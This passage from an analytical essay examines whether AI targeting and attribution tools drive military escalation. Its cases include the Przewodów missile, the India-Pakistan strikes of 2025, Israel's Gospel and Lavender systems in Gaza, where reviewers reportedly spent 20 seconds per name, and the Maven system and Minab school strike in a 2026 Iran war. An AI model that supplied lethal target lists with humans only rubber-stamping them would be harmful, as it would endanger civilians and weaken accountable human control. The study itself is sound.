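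An American official also said on Wednesday that the Ukrainian military had told Washington of an attempt to intercept a Russian missile near that place at that time, which helped with attribution. EA WorldView posted this about two hours before it posted Zelensky's statement that he had no doubt the missile was not Ukrainian. A government under attack can give two accounts of the same event, and a program that relied on Zelensky's statement as Ukraine's account would have used the less accurate one.

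### A confident answer in the first hour

If a program had announced at 16:40 that the missile was Ukrainian, the Polish and American governments would have known its origin before the question became public. The White House could have contradicted the AP within minutes, and stock markets, which fell on the reports, might have held steady. The announcement would probably not have prevented the quarrel with Kyiv, since Zelensky went on denying that the missile was Ukrainian well after Biden had spoken. The benefits would have been modest because no government was about to shoot at Russia that evening.

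If the program had answered "Russia, 95 per cent", the harm could have been greater. The AP alert is a partial test of this. It sent a confident wrong answer to thousands of newsrooms, and the American and Polish governments were still able to hold back because they had their own sensors to check it against. A wrong answer from an official system would have come from those same sensors, leaving less to check it against. The Polish foreign ministry might have said "Russian" instead of "Russia-made", and governments find it hard to withdraw a public accusation like that. Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, was asking foreign diplomats to be "measured", which would have been harder with such a number in circulation.

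Moscow could not easily have corrected the mistake either. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, tried to call his Russian counterpart that evening but could not get through. The Russian defence ministry denied firing at the area, and this time the denial was true, but few people in Warsaw had much reason to believe it.

Even so, a war would have been unlikely. Article 5 lets each ally decide what help to give, and Cazalet thought invoking it over an isolated accident would go against its spirit. Russia would also have been unlikely to attack NATO by firing a single missile at a farm.

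If a false accusation does *h* times as much harm as an early right answer does good, a program is worth consulting in the first hour only if its probability of being right is above *h*/(1 + *h*), or about 95 per cent at *h* = 20. *h* is large when leaders have no deadline, because early answers are then worth little. It falls when more missiles are on the way, which makes a less reliable program attractive.

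### Pahalgam: a quick accusation and a two-week wait

On 22 April 2025 gunmen shot and killed 26 civilians in the Baisaran Valley, a meadow near Pahalgam that is popular with tourists. The Resistance Front, a militant group that India regards as a front for the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack. A few days later it withdrew the claim, saying its accounts had been hacked.

On 23 April, before that dispute was resolved, India's government announced that the attack had cross-border links and suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus. Police soon named suspects, two of them Pakistanis. Pakistan denied any part in the attack. Its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, offered to cooperate with a neutral investigation, but India did not take up the offer.

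The gunmen came and left on foot, so there was no missile track to consult. Indian officials said Pakistan was behind them, citing communications between the attackers and Pakistan, and social media accounts linked to Lashkar-e-Taiba that had repeated the original claim of responsibility. They published little of the underlying evidence. In late July, Indian forces killed three men in Kashmir, and the interior minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that tests had matched the men's rifles to cartridges from the meadow. If the match was correct, India confirmed who the gunmen were about 11 weeks after the war ended. The cartridges still could not show whether anyone in the Pakistani state had ordered the attack.

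India struck on 7 May, 15 days after the attack. Better software had not shortened the wait, since India took 11 days to respond to an attack on an army base at Uri in 2016 and 12 to respond to a suicide bombing at Pulwama in 2019. India announced who was responsible on the first day, so attribution did not account for most of the delay. It spent the two weeks choosing targets, preparing its forces and briefing other governments.

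### From militant camps to air bases

The first strikes hit nine places that India said militants used, including sites it linked to the groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. India called the attack measured and said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. Pakistan said the strikes killed 31 people, including women and children, and that it shot down five Indian aircraft. Weeks later, India admitted losing some aircraft but did not say how many.

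On 8 May India said that Pakistan had sent drones and missiles at Indian military sites during the night, which Pakistan denied. India responded by attacking Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. The targets therefore first widened after a second disputed attribution. India said that 300 to 400 Pakistani drones crossed the border the following night. Pakistan said that India was using the Harop, a successor to the radar-hunting Harpy.

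Early on 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is close to the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan launched an operation against Indian bases the same morning. In three days India's targets had gone from militant camps to radars to airfields.

That afternoon Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to cease fire at 17:00 Indian time. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop fighting. President Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, while India maintains that the two militaries settled it directly. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held after that.

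People ordered each of these strikes, and the known evidence does not suggest that machines drove the sequence. But in October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who was in charge of the Indian army's information systems during the fighting, told reporters that the army had used AI tools to collate electronic intelligence, merge data from many sensors and help rank threats. Outsiders have had no way to check this claim.

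Taken at face value, the claim is about locating Pakistani radars and units, not about who was behind the Pahalgam attack. The software may have made the strikes of 8 May quicker to plan. The air bases were large, fixed and already mapped, so India hardly needed AI to find them. In 2019, too, Pakistan answered an Indian air strike within about a day, and the two air forces then fought over Kashmir.

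A change in Indian policy may matter more than the software. On 12 May Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would no longer distinguish between the planners of terrorist attacks and the governments that sponsor them. Under that rule, India needs much weaker evidence that Pakistan's leaders ordered an attack and mainly has to show that a group based in Pakistan carried it out. Software helps least with showing who gave the order, so the remaining work is easier to speed up. The next wait between an attack and India's response could be much shorter than 15 days.

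### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party sets off between two powers. They worried, for example, that a smaller nuclear state might fire a missile that the United States would blame on the Soviet Union. James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, revived the idea in a 2021 article. He argues that AI and cyberattacks make this kind of provocation possible for more actors, including groups with no nuclear weapons. These actors could feed false data into a warning system, or release a convincing fake recording of a leader during a crisis, when the other side has little time to check it.

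Suppose militants launch a dozen cheap drones at an Indian air base from a field in Pakistan. Radar software correctly traces the drones to Pakistani soil within a minute, and image software correctly identifies a model that the Pakistani army flies. An officer may conclude from these results that Pakistan has attacked, though neither shows who ordered the launch. Evidence about the orders may take months to gather, so leaders have to decide without it and may treat the flight path as proof of who was responsible.

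Both cases contain traces of this problem. Mateusz Morawiecki, then Poland's prime minister, told parliament the day after the explosion that Russia might have fired near the border in the hope of causing such an incident. In a 2025 interview, a journalist asked Duda whether Zelensky had pressed him to say the missile was Russian. He replied "you could say that", and added that he saw it as an attempt to draw Poland into the war. Zelensky said at the time that he was relying on reports from his commanders, and he may have sincerely believed a mistaken account that suited him. Nobody staged the explosion, so this was not an attempt to start a catalytic war, but Ukraine, already at war, had a reason to care whom its neighbours blamed.

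Johnson's argument has weaknesses. A provocateur can start a crisis but cannot control it, and may become one of its victims. Governments are also slower to blame a convenient culprit because they know false-flag attacks happen. And if the Pahalgam gunmen wanted a war between India and Pakistan, rifles were enough to start one. AI might help most against governments that are harder to provoke, but that is a guess, since nobody has yet used it to start a war.

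### Evidence that clears the innocent

Fast attribution can also prevent a war, and Przewodów is a good example. Russia had not fired the missile, but Poland did not trust its denial. Data from NATO's sensors showed that the denial was true. The alliance had passed radar tracks to Poland, and Washington shared classified information with its allies before their ambassadors met on Wednesday morning. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, afterwards praised the American response as measured and professional. Better software could have identified the missile's origin by the evening of the strike.

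This works best when radar has tracked something in flight. It would expose a country that fired a missile and blamed a neighbour, but would do little to identify gunmen on foot. In the drone example, it might make things worse, because the tracks would point to Pakistan and every ally that checked them would agree.

Evidence also has to persuade people who don't already trust whoever holds it. Poland and the United States are allies and could look at the same radar tracks. Ukraine, the country under suspicion, at first could not join the investigation, and Zelensky complained, saying he wanted to see the number on the missile. OSW (2022), a Polish state research centre, noted that Ukraine began to change its position because of information from Poland and the United States. India and Pakistan have no shared radar picture and no investigators whom both accept. Publishing tracks would also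 show each country what the other's radars can see.

A system built for attribution could at least report the missile's path, its launcher and who ordered the launch as separate answers. On 15 November 2022 it might have shown a path from western Ukraine within minutes and a probable Ukrainian launcher once someone had photographed the debris, with "ordered by" left blank. An officer who saw the blank would know to ask about the order. A single figure for "attribution confidence" would have hidden that gap.

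## Target: machine-generated target lists in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 gunmen led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel knew at once who had attacked it, without the doubts that followed the explosion in Przewodów. It soon ran short of targets in Gaza, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to nominate more.

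Most of what outsiders know about this software comes from anonymous officers. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news website, published their accounts in November 2023 and April 2024, and the IDF rejected the central claims. The New York Times and The Washington Post published their own investigations in December 2024.

### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. According to The Washington Post, it combines hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One program looks for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a stored list of places and people the military may attack.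 A separate system, Fire Factory, helps plan the air strikes (IEMed, 2025).

The Lavender program deals with people. *‘Lavender’*, Abraham's April 2024 report for +972, cites six intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. They said the army gave the program data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learned which features these men shared, looked for them in the rest of the population, and gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The Washington Post's sources said a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed his phone number or address.

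Officers then chose the score above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the list grew and shrank with this threshold and reached 37,000 names at its peak. That figure is not a count of people whom Israel killed or tried to kill. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program also flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

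Other software tracked the people on the list. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a flagged man entered his family's home, and the air force often bombed him there, according to Abraham's sources.

### What the human reviewer did

Abraham's sources said that the army gave blanket approval for using Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers did not have to look at the underlying intelligence on junior militants. B. said that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval" and spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm from the voice on the phone that the target was a man.

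The IDF (2024), by contrast, calls Lavender a database that organizes existing intelligence, and says it is not a list of people whom the army may attack. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must then decide on the strike after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also describe the tools as only a "very preliminary" part of targeting, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

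The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because much of the IDF's statement describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did. The rules could have required analysts to check every name even if some analysts didn't. But the IDF also denies that it ever permitted the practice, which directly contradicts the officers.

Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the anonymous testimony, but later reporting supports parts of it. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that checks varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that superiors would have overruled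 any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The Washington Post reported that the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support Lavender's predictions before the war, but only one once the war began. One person told the newspaper that cutting the work in half was acceptable in wartime, but that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work".

The reports differ on what Lavender is. Kingsley's sources describe a database of phone numbers and home addresses, which is close to the IDF's version, while the Post's sources, like Abraham's, describe scores. All three outlets relied heavily on unnamed people, and some officers may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the reports may not be fully independent. Review most likely ranged from careful to almost none, and was weakest for junior men in the first weeks.

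### Minutes per target

With invented numbers, the problem is easy to see. Ten reviewers who each work 600 minutes a day have 6,000 minutes between them. The time for each target is

(reviewers × minutes each) / targets

| Targets a day | Time for each with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 minutes | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 100 |
| 10,000 | 36 seconds | 1,000 |

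If software suggests ten times as many targets, reviewers have a tenth of the time for each, unless the army adds reviewers or lets suggestions wait. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had complained in a book about the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The ten reviewers would need about a year to review 37,000 names at an hour each, or about two days at 20 seconds each.

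Workload does not fully explain the 20 seconds, though. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, and that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. If all 300 had spent 10 hours a day on Lavender's names, they could have given each of the 37,000 more than an hour within two weeks. They also had buildings to assess and people to locate, so the true figure would be much lower, but even a tenth of that time would have allowed nearly seven minutes per name, about 20 times what B. described. One of Abraham's sources said the reviews were short because a junior militant did not justify an officer's time.

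A short review also misses certain kinds of mistakes. Abraham's sources said that most of Lavender's errors came from phones that had changed hands. A soldier listening for a man's voice would notice if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but would approve the strike if the phone had gone to his son or brother.

The 90 per cent figure also came from a sample, so it could stop being true when officers moved the threshold. Suppose that a threshold of 80 flags 20,000 people and 90 per cent of them are militants, so the list has 2,000 mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 17,000 people who look less like known militants, and perhaps only 60 per cent of them are militants. The list would then have 37,000 names and 8,800 mistakes, an error rate of 24 per cent, but an officer who remembered the original check would still expect 10 per cent. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of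 AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no sign that the IDF had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

### When the list runs out

The escalation argument is that air campaigns used to slow or stop when their target lists ran out, and that software removes this limit. The figures come mostly from +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the November 2023 investigation that described Gospel.

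| Israeli campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until early 2023, said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. This increase of about 700-fold overstates the system's effect, because the army's staff could evidently work much faster in wartime. At 50 a year, they would have needed more than a century to prepare the targets the army struck in 2014.

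The number of days before a list runs out depends on its length (*B*), the number of strikes a day (*r*) and the number of new targets a day (*p*):

days = *B* / (*r* − *p*)

At 400 strikes a day, a list of 2,000 targets lasts five days. If software adds 100 targets a day, the list lasts less than seven days, and if it adds 400 a day, the list never runs out. Adding targets faster therefore makes little difference to how long the list lasts until the rate nearly matches the rate of attack, when the difference becomes very large.

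In the 2021 war, the system was already producing 100 targets a day, but the air force was striking about 136 a day, and intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that after ten days it had no targets of military value left. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, weapons stores and rocket launchers, but by October 2023 the army also allowed officers to attack the lowest-ranking fighters, which gave the software tens of thousands more people to look for.

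There is less evidence that running out of targets has ended a war. The same sources said the air force ran out of targets after about three weeks in 2014, but the war lasted 51 days. In its last four days Israel bombed four tall buildings, which the security establishment said was meant to pressure Hamas. The 2021 war ended a day or so after the targets ran out, though that could be a coincidence.

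The evidence for 2023 is better. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force went through much of its pre-war list within days. Two people told the Post that refilling the target bank with AI let the campaign continue uninterrupted. Some of Abraham's sources described the same thing on a smaller scale. B. said that on days without enough targets above the threshold, officers lowered it and attacked, while superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 names to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In an earlier war, a shortage of targets would probably have meant fewer strikes.

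### Orders or software?

The alternative explanation is that political and military leaders decided how hard to bomb, and the software only helped to carry out the decision. The order of events supports this. At 13:00 on 7 October, according to Kingsley, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to attack fighters of every rank and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had often been zero and rarely reached ten. The next day another order limited the number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day in total, and two days later the leadership removed that limit. The target bank had not yet run out when the first of these orders took effect.

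The pace of the bombing also supports this. The IDF said it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day. The average fell to about 410 a day over the next 30 days. The bombing was fastest while the army still had many targets from before the war. Half of the early targets were what the army called "power targets", mainly tall residential blocks and public buildings, which the air force could hit without a program identifying junior militants.

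The bombing later slowed, although the software remained available. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. Over the same period it began to save ammunition and tightened its rules under foreign pressure. An officer told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army ended it mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. His dates are hard to reconcile with other officers' claim that blanket approval for Lavender came two weeks into the war, which would leave little time to use the list as they described. But if he is roughly right, the list still held tens of thousands of names when the mass bombing stopped.

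Two Israeli strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, come close to a controlled comparison. Before attacking his home in 2014, Israel telephoned neighbours twice and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it bombed the house where he was visiting relatives without any warning, killing him and 20 members of his family. Software may have helped to locate him the second time, but Israel had known who he was for years, and the rules on warnings and civilian deaths had changed between the two strikes.

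Still, an order to attack all junior militants would have been nearly impossible to carry out in a few weeks if analysts had needed to build each case by hand. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked these militants before the war. The army could have bombed just as heavily without Lavender. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reports that it bombarded residential areas when it could not locate commanders underground. But without Lavender, it would probably have bombed different places and killed different people.

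It is harder to know whether leaders would have given the order without tools that made it practical. The IDF had been promoting its target machine since 2021, so leaders knew roughly what it could do. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that looser limits on civilian casualties combined with faster targeting caused the higher death toll. On the available evidence, the orders seem to have set the intensity in the first days, and the software then helped sustain it when the original list ran out.

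### Why Gaza says little about war between states

Under RAND's definition of escalation, the bombing probably qualifies as vertical and deliberate, since Israel's leaders meant to do far more than in earlier campaigns. But the upstream account is mainly about one side's speed provoking a dangerous response from the other. Hamas fired thousands of rockets, but it had no air force or nuclear weapons that it might fear losing. In the flash-war model, its *g* was well below 1 because it could not respond on a similar scale. Israel's attacks grew because of its own decisions, and an enemy's misreading of them played little part.

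If the officer who spoke of saving bombs for Lebanon was right, fear of a wider war also held Israel back in at least one respect. Two states with large arsenals might restrain each other in a similar way, or they might hurry to use their weapons first, and the Gaza case is not enough to tell which is more likely.

Israel also had unusual access to data because it controls Gaza's telephone networks and could follow the phones of most of the population. A government could rarely do this to another state, though Israel has come closer than most in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Israel had penetrated street cameras and payment platforms there, killed the supreme leader at the start of the 2026 war and, by its own count, killed more than 250 other senior officials afterwards. That target list was short and limited to very important people, unlike Lavender's. The American use of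 the Maven Smart System in the same war is a closer parallel to Gospel.

Running out of targets could matter more in a conflict between states, because governments call each other in the hours after a first round of strikes. India's opening attack on Pakistan in May 2025 hit nine sites. If software had generated 200 more by the next morning, commanders would have had a ready reason to continue, and diplomats would have had less time to intervene. A long list does not rule out a pause, however. Israel and Hamas agreed to a week-long ceasefire in late November 2023, when Israel still had far more names on its list than it had attacked.

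## Target: the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets that day and more than 13,000 by April, according to US Central Command figures reported by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Staff relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a platform that gathers intelligence, proposes targets and suggests weapons, to prepare the strikes. Unlike Hamas, Iran could retaliate with ballistic missiles and drones that reached American bases across the Middle East, so this war is a better test than Gaza of whether faster targeting widens a conflict.

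### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and the data company Palantir took over, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian harm monitor Airwars, describes two main products. One is a set of image-recognition models trained on drone and satellite footage to detect objects such as vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, which combines the models' results with radar, text reports and other data on a single screen. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described it to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots, each showing a location's coordinates and elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly.

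Set against the six steps, the published descriptions look roughly like this.

| Step | What Maven contributes | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects objects in drone and satellite imagery | Decide what to look for |
| Fix | Combines feeds, gives a position and a confidence score | Accept or reject the identification |
| Track | Follows objects and studies their patterns of movement | Decide what to keep watching |
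| Target | Suggests weapons, ranks courses of action | Order the strike or ask a superior |
| Engage | Nothing in these descriptions | Fire the weapon |
| Assess | Displays outcomes on the same screen | Judge the result |

Maven is a decision-support system with a human in the loop. Its confidence score is easy to misread. A model may correctly identify a two-storey building inside a wall with 99 per cent confidence, but an officer cannot tell from the score who uses the building. That information usually comes from a database that people maintain.

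The contribution of language models is less clear. NDTV puts Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, at the "heart" of the system. An essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks describes Maven as running Claude during the war and helping to generate and prioritize targets. Neither account explains which tasks Claude did or ties it to a particular strike. Maven's image models were in the field in December 2017, years before Claude existed, so Claude can't have been essential for spotting objects such as trucks. It would most naturally be used with text, for instance to read intelligence reports, answer a planner's questions or draft options.

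Maven seems to have sped up staff work the most. In earlier wars, staff could take hours to prepare a proposed target list, including checking that each target suited the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

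### How much of the list existed before the war

A staff can spend months preparing a thousand strikes and then launch them all in one day, so a count that high does not by itself show that targeting ran at machine speed. The published counts do not separate targets that planners chose before the war from those they found during it, but the pace of strikes over time gives a clue.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
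|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next three days | about 1,000 | about 330 |
| 4 to 31 March | about 9,000 | about 320 |
| 1 to 7 April | about 2,000 | about 290 |

The second row relies on a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that AI had helped the military hit 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, using more than 2,000 munitions. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic. The table assumes that he meant the first 96 hours of the war. The third row uses the Trump administration's count of 11,000 targets on 31 March, and the last row assumes that the total of 13,000 covers the period up to the 8 April ceasefire. All the figures are rounded.

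On these figures, the pace of strikes on the first day was about three times that of any later period. Planners would produce this pattern if they had built up a list of targets beforehand, and a surprise attack would look much the same with any software. The pace then barely changed for five weeks. It averaged about 330 targets a day over the whole campaign, fewer than the 429 a day that Israel struck in the first 35 days of its Gaza campaign, though Iran is much farther from American bases than Gaza is from Israeli ones.

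Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in this war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If he meant the weeks before the war, planners had about 2,000 targets ready, enough to cover the four days in Stanley's declaration.

Sankar was promoting his company's product, and the comparison can't be like for like. By his numbers, the labour per target fell by a factor of more than 1,000. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have had about five minutes per target. That is enough time to confirm an existing entry and assign a weapon, but not to investigate a site from scratch. American databases had listed some Iranian sites for years, so many targets had probably been found long before Maven was involved.

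Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 strikes gives an average of about 86 seconds between strikes. *War on the Rocks* treats this widely quoted figure as the time per targeting decision, but planners may have studied some targets for months and others for a few minutes, and several teams could work at once.

The later weeks are a better test of speed, because if only 2,000 targets were ready, the military needed about 11,000 more during the war. Some would have been mobile launchers that drones had just found, and others would have been old database entries or sites that needed a second strike. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), in Foreign Policy In Focus, claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. That may be true, but the Reuters report it links to dates from 20 March, before the campaign reached that total.

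### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that protects its political system. Early accounts mention one missile, and later accounts mention two. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the second hit after frightened children had gathered around their teachers.

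Reported death tolls for the Minab school strike vary. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, also gives 168, and Democracy Now! reported over 170. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* later reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Some headlines give only the number of children, which can be mistaken for a lower total.

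The Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the missiles were American. Officials did not make that finding public.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from Bloomberg, which in September cited more than two dozen current and former American officials familiar with the matter. Many news outlets repeated its findings, which is not independent confirmation. The school's land belonged to the IRGC compound until a wall separated them about ten years before the war. Amnesty International dated the wall to between 2013 and 2016, while Bloomberg's sources said satellite images showed it by about 2017. Images from 2018 showed bright paint, a football pitch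 and markings for children's games.

In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

The New York Times had earlier found that targeting officials relied on satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. This appears to conflict with the 2018 images, since a picture from 2019 should have shown the football pitch. The officials may have had an older picture, or nobody may have looked closely at the one they had.

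The Pentagon also has civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians live and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The government had cut their staff, and no one on them reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

### What remains unproven about AI at Minab

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Both statements could be true, because staff may have trusted the software to make a check that nobody had built into it. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, since the staff would have been relying on the absence of a warning. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence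 behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said that these had already found some anomalies.

There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or picked the school. A human planner with a printed copy of the database could have picked it too. It is also not known what the officer who approved the strike saw on the screen, how long that officer had to decide, or whether anyone asked for a recent picture. The Pentagon's report might answer these questions. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reported that investigators began interviewing service members in March. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October to hold the report until after 3 November at the earliest, although it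 had been nearly finished for months.

The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the target because it believed the building belonged to a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases still placed the embassy at an old address. That campaign was much slower than the one in Iran, and its planners had far fewer targets to check.

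Analysts left the entry uncorrected from 2019 to early 2026, when nobody was in a hurry, which is also evidence against blaming speed alone. But speed may have removed the last chance to catch the error. Officials said that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalize targets, and a careful reviewer with an hour and a new photograph would probably have seen a school. People chose to give that order and to cut the staff, and Maven made it easier to carry out the order with the staff who were left.

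Speed also increases the number of mistakes by allowing more strikes, even if each strike is no more likely to go wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that one database entry in 1,000 is as badly out of date as Minab's and that nobody catches it. A campaign against 100 targets would then have about a 10 per cent chance of hitting at least one such site, and a campaign against 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance. A campaign against 13,000 would hit 13 on average. An air force that increases its strikes therefore has to lower its error rate by the same factor to avoid making more mistakes.

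Most such mistakes would be tragedies for the victims but would not change the course of a war. However, a longer target list makes it more likely that one mistake will involve a third country. After the Belgrade bombing, crowds in China attacked American diplomatic buildings and the Chinese government suspended military talks with the United States, though no fighting followed. A similar strike on a site with Russian or Chinese personnel during a crisis might be harder to contain.

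The consequences of the Minab school strike were mainly legal and diplomatic. In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in another strike, which killed 22 people in the city of Lamerd. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights". The school strike is unlikely to have caused Iran's retaliation, which began within hours of the first strikes on the country.

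### Iran's retaliation, in order

Iran attacked American bases across the Middle East with missiles and drones on the first day of the war. American forces and their partners intercepted most of them. Army investigators later called the attack "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

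Iran's retaliation can be explained without the pace of American targeting. Israel had killed Iran's supreme leader at the start of the war and had joined the United States in a very large attack on the country. Any government able to respond probably would have. In June 2025, after American bombers struck a few Iranian nuclear sites, Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, even though the United States had taken its time to plan those strikes. The comparison suggests that the choice to attack led Iran to retaliate and that the scale and aims of the attack determined how severe the retaliation was. Machine speed may have contributed to the scale, but the president and his advisers chose the aims.

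The deadliest attack on American troops came the next morning, 1 March, when a drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six US Army reservists. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) carries an Associated Press account of the Army's report. The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7:00, a loudspeaker gave the all-clear at about 9:38, and the drone came through the roof shortly before 10:00. No radar had detected it. The Army found that "every effort" had been made to prevent deaths. Some survivors disagree, and one has filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress.

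Before the war, commanders moved the operations centre from a nearby Army base to the port, to spread out forces that Iran might target. They judged that Iran would be reluctant to attack a commercial port. Soldiers on the site said they had seen prewar American intelligence showing the location on an Iranian target list. The move was meant to protect the troops, but it put a military target in another country's port, and the commanders misjudged what Iran was willing to hit.

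Iran did not need fast targeting for this strike, because the command post was a fixed building. If the soldiers are right, the port was already on Iran's target list, and Iran could have used that list whether the United States had struck 100 targets the day before or 1,000.

Iran also attacked the Gulf states themselves, a clear case of horizontal escalation that made the war regional. These countries host American forces, and Iran may have hoped they would press Washington to stop, but this motive is hard to prove. The attacks declined later in the month, and the ceasefire followed on 8 April.

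### Did Iranian units fire on orders given in advance?

Pre-delegation, which gives local commanders permission to fire in advance, could cause a successful strike on a country's leaders to escalate the war. Killing the leaders would not stop the missiles, and it may remove the only people able to order a halt.

In the late 2000s Iran's IRGC reorganized into provincial commands, partly so that units could keep fighting if they lost contact with headquarters. On the first day of the war, Iran lost its supreme leader and still launched a huge attack within hours, which fits this design.

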